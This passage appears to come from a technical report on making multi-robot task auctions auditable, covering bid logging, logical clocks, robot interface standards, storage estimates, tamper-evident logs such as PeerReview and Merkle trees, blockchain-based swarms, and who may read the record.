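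Suppose the operator notices the late bid and swaps R1 and R2 by hand. The fleet then finishes in 20 robot minutes, as it should have. Without an entry for the override, an auditor would find that the auctioneer gave T1 to R2 but R1 did it, and it would look as if R1 had not followed its assignment.

### Losing bids, refusals and silence

An auditor can check the award of T1 to R2 for 5 minutes only by comparing it with the other bids, so R3's losing bid of 8 is as important to record as the winning one.

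Bids that no robot sent, such as R2's 6 minutes for T2, are harder to recover. R2 could calculate and store a bid for every task it sits out, but this would use computing time on bids that can't win. It takes less computing for R2 to write a short entry, "no bid for T2, already holds T1", with its position and versions, so that an engineer can work out the 6 minutes later if anyone asks.

When bidding closes, the auctioneer should also record which invited robots didn't answer. To do this, it needs a register of the fleet, which Open-RMF's dispatcher does not have. A robot that declines should give its reason, since a low battery and a crashed program need different repairs.

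A missing reply can also decide a route negotiation. In Open-RMF's traffic software, a robot's negotiator automatically forfeits if it does not answer within a set time, according to ROS's *Class Negotiation*. The log should show whether a negotiator forfeited because it found no workable route or because it ran out of time.

Failed negotiations need to be recorded because the robots may keep moving afterwards. In *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, alex-roba asked for a mechanism to stop them. The developer mxgrey replied in February 2025 that the developers had deliberately let the robots move, partly because vendors had given assurances about their robots' own collision avoidance. mxgrey added that the developers had since changed their minds based on experience and were rewriting the negotiation system. Until a site replaces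 the old system, its position log will show robots driving after a failed negotiation just as they would after a successful one.

### Which came first

Computer clocks drift apart, so a reader who relies on time stamps to order the events in a joined record can get the order wrong. Suppose the auctioneer announces T1 at 10:00:00.000 and closes bidding two seconds later. It awards T1 to R2 at 10:00:02.050. R1 sends its bid at 10:00:02.200, and the bid arrives at 10:00:02.300.

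But R1's clock is 0.5 seconds slow, so R1 stamps the bid 10:00:01.700. An investigator who sorts all the entries by time stamp will see a bid of 4, then the close, then an award to a bid of 5, as though the auctioneer had ignored the lowest bid.

The auctioneer's own sequence of events corrects this. The auctioneer received R2's bid, then R3's, closed bidding, made the award, and only then received R1's bid. All five events happened in one program, so their order does not depend on any other clock.

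#### Lamport's clocks

Leslie Lamport generalised this idea in 1978. In his scheme, an event comes before another if it could have influenced it: because it happened earlier in the same program, because it was the sending of a message that the other received, or through a chain of such steps. This is causal order. Each program keeps a counter, starting at 0, and follows three rules:

- Before recording any event, add 1 to the counter.
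- When sending a message, attach the counter's value.
- When receiving a message, take the larger of your own counter and the attached value, then add 1.

If one event could have influenced another, the first event always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove influence. Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each program keeps one counter for every participant. It adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it compares the two lists, keeps the larger value in each position, and then adds 1 to its own counter.

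Here are both clocks for the auction of T1. The four positions in the vector stand for the auctioneer, R1, R2 and R3.

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer announces T1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| R1 receives the announcement | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| R1 sends its bid of 4 | 3 | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| R2 receives the announcement | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| R2 sends its bid of 5 | 3 | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
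| R3 receives the announcement | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| R3 sends its bid of 8 | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| Auctioneer receives R2's bid | 4 | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Auctioneer receives R3's bid | 5 | (3, 0, 2, 2) |
| Auctioneer closes bidding | 6 | (4, 0, 2, 2) |
| Auctioneer awards T1 to R2 | 7 | (5, 0, 2, 2) |
| Auctioneer receives R1's bid | 8 | (6, 2, 2, 2) |

R1 and R2 both sent their bids at Lamport time 3, and the award came at 7. The Lamport numbers do not show which bid the auctioneer had when it made the award. Vectors are compared position by position. Every number in R2's bid, (1, 0, 2, 0), is less than or equal to its counterpart in the award, (5, 0, 2, 2), so R2's bid could have influenced the award. R1's bid, (1, 2, 0, 0), is lower than the award in the first position but higher in the second, so neither the bid nor the award could have influenced the other. The 0 in R1's position of the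 award means that no message from R1 had reached the auctioneer, directly or indirectly.

An auditor doesn't need vector clocks when there is a single auctioneer, because the auctioneer's numbered receipts and a reference in each bid to the announcement it answers give the same answer. Vector clocks are more useful in a fleet without an auctioneer, for example when R1 and R2 both set off for T1. If R2's entry for "keep T1" has a 0 in R1's position, R1's claim had not reached R2. A higher number doesn't prove that the claim had reached R2, because R3 might have received it and then sent R2 a message about something else, which would raise the number without passing on the claim.

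Logical clocks also miss any influence that doesn't pass through a recorded message. If R1's camera detects R2 heading for an aisle and R1 gives way, neither clock registers R2's effect on R1.

#### Why clock times still matter

Causal order proves that the award came before the auctioneer received R1's bid. It does not show whether R1 was slow or something delayed the bid on the way, which is what R1's maker wants to know. A naive reading of the time stamps suggests that the network was at fault, because R1 stamped the bid 01.700 and it arrived at 02.300, apparently after 0.6 seconds in transit.

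R1's log can resolve this if it records when the announcement arrived. The announcement arrived at 10:00:00.100, which R1 stamped 09:59:59.600. R1 sent its bid 2.1 seconds later by the same clock. The window was only 2 seconds, so the bid would have been late even with no network delay. A constant clock error doesn't affect this result because it cancels out when one timestamp is subtracted from the other.

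The same two messages also give limits for the error. According to the stamps, R1 received the announcement 0.4 seconds before the auctioneer sent it, which is impossible, so R1's clock must be at least 0.4 seconds slow. The bid cannot have arrived before R1 sent it, so the clock is at most 0.6 seconds slow. Robots should therefore log what they receive as well as what they send, and record any correction to their clocks.

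The auctioneer's receipt may also show a time later than the bid's arrival, because a busy program may leave a message in a queue and record it only when it reads it. If R1's maker disputes the result, a time stamp from the auctioneer's network interface would show whether the bid had been waiting in the queue.

### Logs that nobody can join

Suppose each robot's supplier provides a complete log, but the entries do not refer to one another and the auctioneer recorded only its awards. At least four explanations of R1's first bid are consistent with these logs, and each would require a different repair.

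| What happened to R1's bid of 4 | What needs attention | Entry that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| It arrived after the close | R1's calculation or the length of the window | A receipt numbered after the close |
| It got lost on the way | The network | R1's record of sending, with no receipt in an unbroken sequence |
| The auctioneer had it and ignored it | The auctioneer's software | A receipt numbered before the close, missing from the bids compared |
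| R1 attached it to the wrong auction | R1's software | A reference to a different announcement |

The logs are missing the identifiers that would link their entries. Each bid needs to include the announcement's identifier, and each award needs to include the bids' identifiers. These take only a few bytes, whereas R1 could add a thousand sensor readings a second to its log and all four accounts would still fit. Engineers have to add the identifiers while the robots are negotiating, because afterwards they can match entries only by time and content, which becomes guesswork when two robots bid the same number of minutes in overlapping auctions.

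An unbroken sequence of entry numbers matters because a missing receipt is informative only if the recorder was working. Nothing is missing between the auctioneer's entries 411 and 412, but if the log jumps from 411 to 415, R1's receipt might have been entry 413. Signatures and hash chains, which make a record tamper-evident, are needed to prove that nobody later removed entries and renumbered the rest.

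### A black box built for one robot

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft open standard for a robot's flight recorder, with a common format for such entries. It defines the ethical black box as a system that securely records date- and time-stamped operational data. The box can be a module beside the robot's control software or a separate process connected over a network. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

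Draft 0.1 has three types of record. A single "meta data" record names the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and can also include the robot's version and serial number. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, with fields for motor commands and positions, battery level, sensor readings, camera frames, typed or spoken commands, and Wi-Fi status. When the storage is full, the box overwrites the oldest robot data first.

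Several of these fields would help explain the late bid. Each robot data record includes both the robot's own time and the box's, so a disagreement between the two clocks is visible. A weak Wi-Fi signal at 10:00:02 would support the theory that the network was slow. Numbering the records is useful too, as the draft's own example shows. Record 13, a command to run, is stamped 08:40:27.100, although it comes between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. The stamp matches that of an earlier "halt" command and was probably copied by mistake, which readers can spot from the record's position.

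For a team of robots, the draft has four main limits:

- It has no dedicated field for messages between robots. A maker could put bids in the manufacturer-definable field, but another maker's tools would not know how to read them.
- The field for decisions is optional, and so is the reason within it. The maker or operator assigns the decision codes, so code 20 could mean "turn left" on R1 and "accept task" on R2.
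- A box's clock may agree with its own robot's clock and still differ from the clock in every other box.
- The records do not refer to entries in other boxes, and the auctioneer is not a social robot, so it has no box at all.

None of this is a fault in a recorder for a single social robot. Winfield and colleagues published the draft as a request for comments. An extension for fleets could add a message record with fields for the sender, the receiver, an identifier and a reference to an earlier message.

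### What deployed interfaces carry

#### ROS 2

ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, includes a recorder called rosbag2. An engineer selects topics, which are named message channels, and the recorder writes each message to a file with its time of arrival. Because the recorder receives messages separately from the auctioneer, it may store a bid that the auctioneer never got, or store two bids in a different order. The file shows what was sent on the network, but the auctioneer's own log is needed to establish which bids it compared.

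A second tool, ros2_tracing, records lower-level events, such as when a program publishes a message and when the function that handles a message starts and ends. An engineer could use it to find which steps took up R1's 2.1 seconds. The trace would not contain the award rule or the reasons for a decision unless a developer added them.

#### Open-RMF

Open-RMF's bid notice contains the request, a task ID and the length of the bidding window. It does not include the award rule. It also gives no closing time on a stated clock, so an adapter that starts counting when the notice arrives will calculate a later closing time than the dispatcher. The returned proposal has five fields, none of which is a task ID, so a record of the proposal without its enclosing message does not show which auction the bid belonged to.

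ROS's *Struct Response* consists of an optional proposal and a list of errors, so an adapter that doesn't bid can still reply with an error. A recorder should keep these errors, since they may be the only evidence of why an idle robot got no work.

The record also needs the version of the message format, because formats change. ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_task_msgs* lists version 4.0.0, dated July 2025, and a release two months earlier that added a "dry_run" field to the bid notice. The name suggests a trial auction. An investigator whose tools dropped the field might search for an award that nobody intended to make.

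The traffic negotiation links its messages better than the auction does. ROS's *NegotiationNotice* gives each conflict a number and a list of participants. ROS's *NegotiationProposal* repeats the conflict number, adds the proposal's version number and sender, and lists the participants whose plans the proposal accommodates. An auditor can use this list to see which other plans were considered in choosing a route.

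Refusals carry less information. ROS's *NegotiationRejection* identifies the proposal, the participant that rejected it and the alternatives offered, but has no field for a reason. ROS's *NegotiationRefusal* contains only the conflict number, so when a participant refuses to negotiate at all, the recorder has to identify the sender some other way. When a negotiator forfeits because it finds no feasible route, it passes on a list of the participants blocking a solution, according to ROS's *Class Negotiator*. An integrator should save that list because it is the nearest thing to a reason in these interfaces.

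The software may not keep negotiation history for long. ROS's *Program Listing for File Negotiation.hpp* includes a setting for how much history the software retains, along with functions that notify other programs when a negotiation changes or ends. An integrator can use these functions to copy each negotiation to permanent storage.

Records can also fail to link an agreed route to the commands that move the robot. batechgroup44, in *Handle negotiation system via fleet adapter*, asked the developers how to tell whether a new navigation command had come from a negotiation. If the engineer who connects the robot can't tell while the system is running, an investigator is unlikely to find out from the robot's log. The adapter should store the conflict number with every command that results from a negotiation.

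#### VDA 5050

Many mixed fleets have no auction. In VDA 5050, a voluntary German industry interface, a central fleet control assigns orders, and the robots carry them out and report back. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) describes version 3.0.0, dated March 2026, which VDA (2026) announced on 20 April.

Each message has a header with a UTC time stamp, the robot's manufacturer and serial number, and a counter that rises by one with each message sent on a topic. Most topics use best-effort delivery, so messages can disappear, and a jump in the counter from 41 to 43 means that one was lost. However, each topic has its own counter, so the counters cannot be used to tell whether a robot sent a status report before or after it received an order. The version number in the header refers to the protocol, not to the robot's software.

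Orders have identifiers and update numbers, and a robot that rejects an order reports an error with a defined type, for example that it already has another order or that the order names an unknown map. This error is more informative than a rejection in Open-RMF's traffic negotiation. Robots can also request permission to enter certain zones or leave their planned path. Fleet control answers "granted", "queued", "rejected" or "revoked", and a robot that gets no answer in time must act as if it had no permission. The record must show that no answer arrived in order to explain why the robot waited.

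The interface does not convey why an order was assigned to a particular robot, because VDA excludes the logic of traffic management from its scope. Fleet control may also hold restrictions on which robots can use which routes, which it does not send to the robots. If a central planner gave T1 to R2 because R1 was barred from an aisle, R1's log would not show that reason. Only the fleet control's supplier can record the costs, restrictions and alternatives behind the choice.

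An investigator can tell from a robot's reported operating mode when a person took over and what happened to the task, but not who it was or why. In "intervened" mode, the robot keeps its order while a person controls it, and in "manual" mode it clears the order.

In VDA 5050, the message that reports a broken connection has an out-of-date time stamp by design. The robot leaves this message with the network's message broker when it connects. If the connection later breaks, the broker publishes the message with its original time stamp, which may be hours old. Anyone reconstructing a lost connection has to use the time when the recorder received the message instead.

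VDA 5050 also has a "logReport" command that tells a robot to create and store a log and report its name. Fleet control could send the command to every robot after an incident, before the robots overwrite any data. The command may fail if a robot has run out of storage space, and the command's description does not prescribe what the log must contain.

#### The ISO work

ISO has been developing an international standard for communications and interoperability between industrial mobile robots. DIN's *ISO/FDIS 21423* (2026) lists the final draft as a May 2026 edition. Robots from different makers can work together through the VDA 5050 interface without any record of why fleet control chose a particular robot, so interoperability does not guarantee auditability. A buyer who sees ISO 21423 in a specification should ask which of the seven events its messages cover and whether those messages refer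 to one another.

### How much storage this takes

Recording every bid takes little storage. If a busy site has 100 robots and 600 tasks an hour, every robot bids for every task, and each bid takes up 300 bytes, the bids would take up 600 × 100 × 300 = 18,000,000 bytes, or 18 MB, an hour. A year of continuous operation would fill about 158 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

For comparison, the example in the ethical black box draft includes a camera frame of 307,200 bytes every ten seconds, which is about 111 MB an hour for one robot, or twice that in the hexadecimal text the draft specifies. The other rows in the table are for the same site and assume 2,000 bytes for the inputs behind each bid and 4 bytes for each position in a vector clock.

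| Data | Per hour |
|---|---|
| All bids, stored once | 18 MB |
| All bids, stored by both the bidder and the auctioneer | 36 MB |
| Vector clocks with 101 positions, on bids alone | 24 MB |
| Inputs behind every bid | 120 MB |
| Camera frames from one robot | 111 MB |
| Camera frames from all 100 robots | 11 GB |

Camera frames for the fleet take up about 600 times as much space as the bids, even at one frame every ten seconds. Full video or laser scans would take up even more. The vector clocks also take up more space than the bids, which is another reason to use simple references where there is an auctioneer.

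These figures suggest different treatment for different data. The fleet should keep every announcement, bid, rejection, award and override in full, together with the inputs behind the bids. Sampling one auction in ten would still reveal that R1's afternoon bids are often late, but it would miss any particular late bid nine times out of ten. Robots can record their positions less often while standing still. They can overwrite camera frames after hours or days, provided that they save the frames around any collision, emergency stop or operator request. The fleet should keep one copy of each version of its maps and software for as long as any entry refers to it.

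Bids should be stored separately from camera frames. The ethical black box would put both in the same storage, and on a 32 GB card, one robot's frames would overwrite its bids after about 12 days. The robot's own bids take up only 180 kB an hour, so reserving 1 GB of the card for them would keep them for about 230 days. The auctioneer's copy can be kept on a server for years.

Saving storage space is therefore a poor reason to discard R1's late bid. Network traffic could be a better reason if every robot had to send 2,000 bytes of inputs with every bid, but the robots can store the inputs locally and upload them while charging. It still makes sense to restrict who can read the record, since suppliers may object that the inputs reveal how their software calculates bids, and camera frames may show people's movements.

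## Protecting the record and deciding who may read it

Several parties to the late bid could gain by altering the record. In R1's log, the announcement arrives at 09:59:59.600 and the bid leaves 2.1 seconds later, so the fault lies with R1's slow calculation. If R1's maker changed the arrival time to 10:00:00.600, the calculation would seem to have taken only 1.1 seconds. The false log would still be consistent with the auctioneer's, because the times would fit accurate clocks and a network delay of 0.6 seconds each way. The auctioneer's supplier could delete the receipt of the bid and claim that no bid arrived. An operator whose staff shortened the bidding window that morning might want the record to show the old setting. After a collision, an insurer holding the logs could delete the entry that obliges it to pay.

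*Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) describes the same difficulty in computer networks that several organisations run together. Each administrator can observe only their own machines and may not want to share information with the others, who may be competitors.

### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular key. R1 has a private key, which stays on the robot, and a public key, which anyone may know. R1's software calculates a signature from the private key and the message "4 minutes for T1". Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches this exact message. If someone changes the 4 to a 3, the check fails. A certificate has to link the public key to R1, because otherwise R1's maker could deny that the key belongs to R1.

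Signing each entry separately leaves two gaps. A supplier can remove a whole entry without affecting the other signatures. R1's maker may well have access to R1's private key, in which case it could rewrite R1's entries and sign the new versions.

A hash chain makes both kinds of change detectable, provided that someone outside holds part of the evidence. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes. The same data always give the same value, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, use this formula:

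h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)) )

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining the data end to end, s(k) is the entry's sequence number, t(k) is its type (such as "send" or "receive"), and c(k) is its content.

An auctioneer that records late messages makes six entries for T1: the announcement, the receipt of R2's bid, the receipt of R3's bid, the close, the award, and the receipt of R1's bid. If the supplier changes the closing time in entry 4, h(4), h(5) and h(6) all change. But the supplier can easily recalculate all three and present a consistent chain. The chain is therefore tamper-evident only if someone else holds a hash that the auctioneer signed earlier. If R2 received a signed h(5) with its award, the supplier cannot change entries 1 to 5 without contradicting that hash. It can still delete entry 6, because h(5) does not depend on that entry.

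A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes it cheap to prove that a single entry belongs to a long log. For entries 3 to 6, the auctioneer builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes these values in pairs, which gives e = H(a‖b) and f = H(c‖d).
3. It hashes the two results into a single root, H(e‖f), signs the root and gives it to the other parties.

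To prove that entry 6 is in the tree, the auctioneer hands over the entry with c and e. The checker calculates d from the entry, f from c and d, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries needs about 20, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take 640 bytes. With a plain chain and one signed hash at the end, the checker might have to follow a million links, reading at least 32 MB of hashes.

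Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade the integrity of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. At the highest level, an outsider can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. They study software agents built on language models and report a median overhead of 8.3 ms for checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records. A buyer of robots could use this scale in a contract, but should also require the auctioneer to hand out its signed hashes regularly.

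### A receipt for the late bid

Suppose R1's maker claims that the bid arrived in time and the auctioneer ignored it, while the auctioneer's supplier claims it arrived after the close. Each party has only a record it wrote itself, so without a signed receipt neither can prove when the bid arrived. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, call such disputes "he-said-she-said situations".

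PeerReview's rule for exchanging messages settles much of this dispute. When R1 sends its bid, it attaches the previous hash in its log, the number of the new entry, and a signature over that number and the new hash. The auctioneer checks these, records that it received the bid, and returns an acknowledgement with the same three items from its own log.

Each side now holds signed evidence about the other's log. R1 can show that the auctioneer entered the bid as number 6, after the close and the award, so the supplier cannot later delete the entry. The auctioneer holds a hash covering R1's entry for the announcement, so R1's maker can no longer change 09:59:59.600 to 10:00:00.600 without detection.

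The receipt still does not prove when R1's bid arrived, because an auctioneer that favoured R2 could leave the bid in its queue until after the close. R1's log limits how long the delay could have been. If the acknowledgement came back 0.2 seconds after R1 sent the bid, the auctioneer held it for at most 0.2 seconds. A time stamp from a network switch that neither company controls would be stronger evidence.

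### How PeerReview checks behaviour

PeerReview also checks whether each participant followed its own program. Each node (in a fleet, a robot or the auctioneer) has several other nodes as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes that the node has given out and ask it for one continuous log containing all of them. This exposes a node that keeps two versions of its log. For example, if an auctioneer showed R1's maker a log in which bidding closed after two seconds and R3's maker one in which it closed after three, it could not produce a single chain containing the hashes of both.

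The witnesses then replay the log by starting a reference copy of the node's software from a saved state, feeding in the recorded inputs, and comparing the outputs with those in the log. The software must be deterministic, so the log must include random number seeds and the times of clock-dependent events. In the example, a witness would enter the bids of 5 and 8 before the close and the bid of 4 after it. If the log showed an award to R3, the witness would have evidence that anyone could check.

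A node with such evidence against it is "exposed". A node that fails to acknowledge a message or produce its log is only "suspected", and can clear itself by responding. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that no correct node is ever exposed, and that any fault affecting a correct node eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of a node involved. The second guarantee requires that the node or at least one of its witnesses works correctly.

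Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video distribution system and an email service. In one email test, three faulty nodes denied having a stored object, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. Under the load of a 25-user email service, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and each log grew by 14.4 MB an hour. On the file server, two witnesses per node cut throughput to about a third because each server also had to replay the others' work. Postponing the audits to quiet periods recovered almost all the lost throughput during short bursts.

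Signing and checking added about 1.5 ms to each request and reply, and each signed hash took 156 bytes. The keys and hash function from 2007 are too weak for a new system, but the figures allow a rough estimate for robots. If 100 robots each bid on 600 tasks an hour, signed hashes on all bids and acknowledgements would add about 19 MB an hour, roughly as much as the bids. The signing and checking would take 90 seconds of processor time an hour across the whole fleet.

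In mixed fleets, replays could also reveal where the robots' software disagrees. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that nodes with different implementations of one protocol can find such disagreements by using their own versions to check each other. If R1's software counted the bidding window from when the announcement arrived and R2's from when it was sent, a replay could expose the difference before it caused a dispute.

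Replays use the witness's time and energy, and R3's maker has little reason to use R3's battery to check R1. Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) criticise PeerReview in *FullReview* for being weak when nodes are selfish. An operator could avoid the problem by running the witnesses on its own servers, if the makers trust the operator.

#### What a protected record leaves open

PeerReview would not flag the auctioneer in the example, because the auctioneer's rule was to reject late bids. Replay checks only whether the auctioneer followed its rules, which Haeberlen and colleagues call the letter of the law, as distinct from its spirit.

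Replay also cannot establish that an input was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Similarly, if R1 calculates its bid from an outdated map, replay will produce the same 4-minute bid. Witnesses can miss messages between colluding nodes and, like logical clocks, they miss any influence that is not carried by a message. Because detection comes after the fault, Haeberlen and colleagues consider accountability insufficient on its own where the effects are serious and irreversible. A collision between robots would be such a case.

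In any protected record, signatures and hashes prove which key signed what and that nobody has changed it since. They don't prove that the content was true, that the signer left nothing out, or that nobody had copied the key. An auctioneer that never records closing times could produce a correctly signed chain that is useless for judging the late bid. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many events it contains.

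### Blockchains in robot swarms

A blockchain is a shared log, and its participants keep copies of it. They group entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, and a consensus protocol determines which block comes next. They can also store a program, called a smart contract, in the chain and agree on its results. In principle, a smart contract could replace the auctioneer, so no single robot or company would run the auction.

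In 2016, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer proposed using blockchains in robot swarms, without implementing one. *A Survey on Blockchain Technology and Its Potential Applications in Distributed Control* (2018) describes an early experiment he ran with Volker Strobel and Marco Dorigo. The robots had to find the most frequent colour in their surroundings. Each kept a copy of the chain and competed as a miner to add blocks. Mining can take more computing power than small robots have.

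In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo used proof of authority, in which only listed robots may add blocks and a majority must agree. Up to 24 small robots on a floor of black and white tiles had to estimate the percentage of white tiles, which was 25%. Some robots were Byzantine, meaning that they departed from their intended behaviour because of a fault or malice. In most tests, these robots always reported 0%.

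The smart contract made the robots pay to report:

- Each robot could collect 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments became rarer.
- Sending an estimate cost 40 tokens.
- After the first round, the contract discarded estimates more than 20 percentage points from the current swarm estimate and averaged the others.
- The senders of accepted estimates got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the rejected senders had paid.

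For example, if the contract rejected three of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots shared 120 tokens and gained about 9.2 each. A robot that kept sending false estimates soon had too few tokens to send another.

With 9 of 24 robots faulty, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, both with real robots and in simulation. In tests with a quarter of the robots faulty, the median error was below 2.1 points, against more than 6.5 for a plain average of all estimates. However, the plain average did not discard outliers, so the comparison does not show how much the blockchain contributed. A trusted server using the scheme's rule for discarding outliers would presumably have rejected the same estimates. In one simulation, the scheme also disadvantaged two honest robots, whose inaccurate early estimates left them with substantially fewer tokens later.

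Anyone in the swarm can read a smart contract's rule, which also makes it easier to evade. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated faulty robots that reported 9 percentage points less than the swarm's average. This was just inside the contract's limit of 10 for rejecting outliers, so the robots pulled the estimate towards zero. Zakir and colleagues attribute this limit to the 2023 experiments, although Strobel and colleagues give it as 20. When half of an eight-robot swarm was faulty from the start, adding honest robots did not help, because the contract rejected their correct estimates as outliers.

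Zakir and colleagues replaced the public rule with a vote. Each robot lists its suspects using its own undisclosed method, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots may vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, and requiring ten worked better than requiring one. In one experiment with the evasive robots, about a third of the swarm remained faulty. The vote also makes auditing harder. An auditor can count the votes against R1 but cannot check the reasons for them, because the methods are hidden from auditors as well as from faulty robots.

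Strobel and colleagues found that the robots could manage the demands of running a blockchain. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the blockchain grew to 73.6 MB, and each robot sent an average of 2.11 KB per second. In an hour-long run with eight real robots, the blockchain software used 26% of the capacity of each robot's small processor.

Delay is a bigger problem for task allocation. Blocks were at least 15 seconds apart, while bidding for T1 closed after two seconds. Strobel and colleagues warn about delays when a smart contract assigns tasks, and suggest that robots might process time-critical data locally. The fleet could hold the auction through ordinary messages and record the result on the blockchain afterwards, but the blockchain would then protect the record without deciding the award.

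Storage also becomes a problem over longer periods. At the site with 100 robots, each robot would have to store all the bids, which add up to 18 MB an hour and would fill the 16 GB cards used in the experiments in about 37 days. *A Time-Segmented Consortium Blockchain for Robotic Event Registration* (2019) describes a chain cut into time segments, with special storage nodes that keep every segment. If the robots kept only recent segments, their cards would not fill up, but the fleet would again depend on a few parties to keep its full history.

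### When a signed log is enough

Strobel and colleagues argue that a tamper-proof system among robots that do not trust one another needs all the components of a blockchain: signatures, a consensus protocol, a decentralised database and, for running programs, smart contracts. This argument is convincing if the robots have to agree on a result and share no trusted party. An audit only has to detect tampering afterwards, which PeerReview does without a consensus protocol.

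| | Signed logs with witnesses | Blockchain on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on tampering | Witnesses detect it later | Other robots reject it |
| Added delay | About 1.5 ms per exchange | At least 15 seconds between blocks |
| Copies | Each node's own log, and copies at its witnesses | The whole record on every robot |
| Protection fails if | A node and all its witnesses collude | More than half the robots collude |

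A signed log is a better choice than a blockchain for R1, R2 and R3 because they already depend on an auctioneer. A blockchain would not stop a company that owns all three robots from rewriting the record, since the company can control their keys and therefore the majority. If the robots have three different owners, any two owners form a majority and could rewrite the record together.

A blockchain makes more sense when a larger group of owners will not accept any one of themselves as auctioneer and their decisions can wait for the next block. In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) propose that robots with such competing owners buy and sell information through a blockchain. Strobel and colleagues also point out that investigators can recover the shared logbook from any one robot, even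 if most of the others are lost. This could be valuable underwater or after a disaster, though in a warehouse, sending copies to a few servers would achieve much the same.

There is little evidence for blockchains in working fleets. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) wrote that research was still limited to proofs of concept tailored to particular tasks and environments, and proposed a more general framework.

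### Who may read the record

A complete record contains information that some parties have good reason to withhold. Arrival times at the packing station and entries for human overrides can reveal how fast each person works and when they take breaks. The inputs behind R1's bids could let a competitor reconstruct its cost function. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy risks increase when language-model agents share information with one another, and robots that exchange bids face a similar problem.

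Rivals can also exploit old bids. Suppose the warehouse pays each robot's owner for the minutes the robot bids. If R2's owner learns from past records that R3 always bids at least 8 for T1 and that R1's bids often arrive late, the owner can raise R2's bid from 5 to 7 and still win.

#### Views for different roles

The operator can give each reader a filtered view of the record. R1's maker might see R1's entries and the closing time, while a workforce representative might see the pace at the packing station but no names. A filtered view may omit an entry without any sign of it, so the auditor should be able to compare the view with signed hashes of the full record and find out who set the filter.

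Filtering can also remove information that a replay needs. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving software that handles cryptographic keys or private information out of the audited part, because any node can inspect that part. If R1's maker leaves out the cost function for the same reason, witnesses can check that R1 sent the bid it had calculated, but not that it calculated the 4 minutes correctly.

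#### Delayed release

Keeping bids secret until bidding closes prevents R3's owner from reacting to them. Strobel and colleagues suggest a method that also works when the robots do not trust whoever collects the messages. Each robot first sends only the hash of its estimate, and reveals the estimate once enough hashes have arrived. The collector then checks that each estimate matches its hash.

In an auction, R1 would have to add a long random number to its bid before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could hash every whole number from 1 to 60 and see which result matched. The method needs a second round of messages, and the auctioneer needs a rule for robots that never reveal their bids.

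A longer delay protects past bids too, but it makes auditing harder. If R1's maker has to wait a month for the closing times, R1 may submit late bids for a month before anyone looks for the cause. By then the robots will have overwritten their camera frames, so nobody can check whether a blocked aisle explained an unusual bid.

#### Single entries with proof

With a Merkle tree, the auctioneer can show R1's maker the closing time and the late receipt without revealing the bids of R2 and R3. In a log of a million entries, the two proofs total 1,280 bytes. They also show each entry's position in the tree, so the maker can verify that the receipt comes after the close. The other bids need random numbers too, because their hashes may appear in the proofs.

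The auditor sees only the entries someone has chosen to disclose. A proof for R2's bid of 5 shows that the bid is in the log, but not that it was the lowest. To check that, the auditor needs every entry from the auction's announcement to its close, and on a busy site these will include entries from other auctions.

Robots can also store hashes of information instead of the information itself. A 2021 method by Castelló Ferrer, Dorigo and others, cited by Strobel and colleagues, encodes a mission in a Merkle tree so that someone who captures a robot cannot learn the swarm's goal from it. An investigator who recovers the robot after an accident would also need the operator's copy of the mission to learn the goal.

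Hashing makes it easier to delete personal data. PeerReview's chain contains the hash of each entry's content, so the operator can delete all the content of an entry that names a packer, keep the hash, and leave the chain verifiable. The auditor can then tell that the entry existed but not what it contained. On a blockchain, every robot would have to delete its own copy.

#### An independent custodian

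An outside organisation can hold evidence that no party to the auction controls. In the version that needs the least data, it receives only the root of a Merkle tree every minute, or about 17 MB of hashes a year. The organisation learns nothing about the bids but can expose later changes to the log. But if the operator loses the log, the roots cannot restore it.

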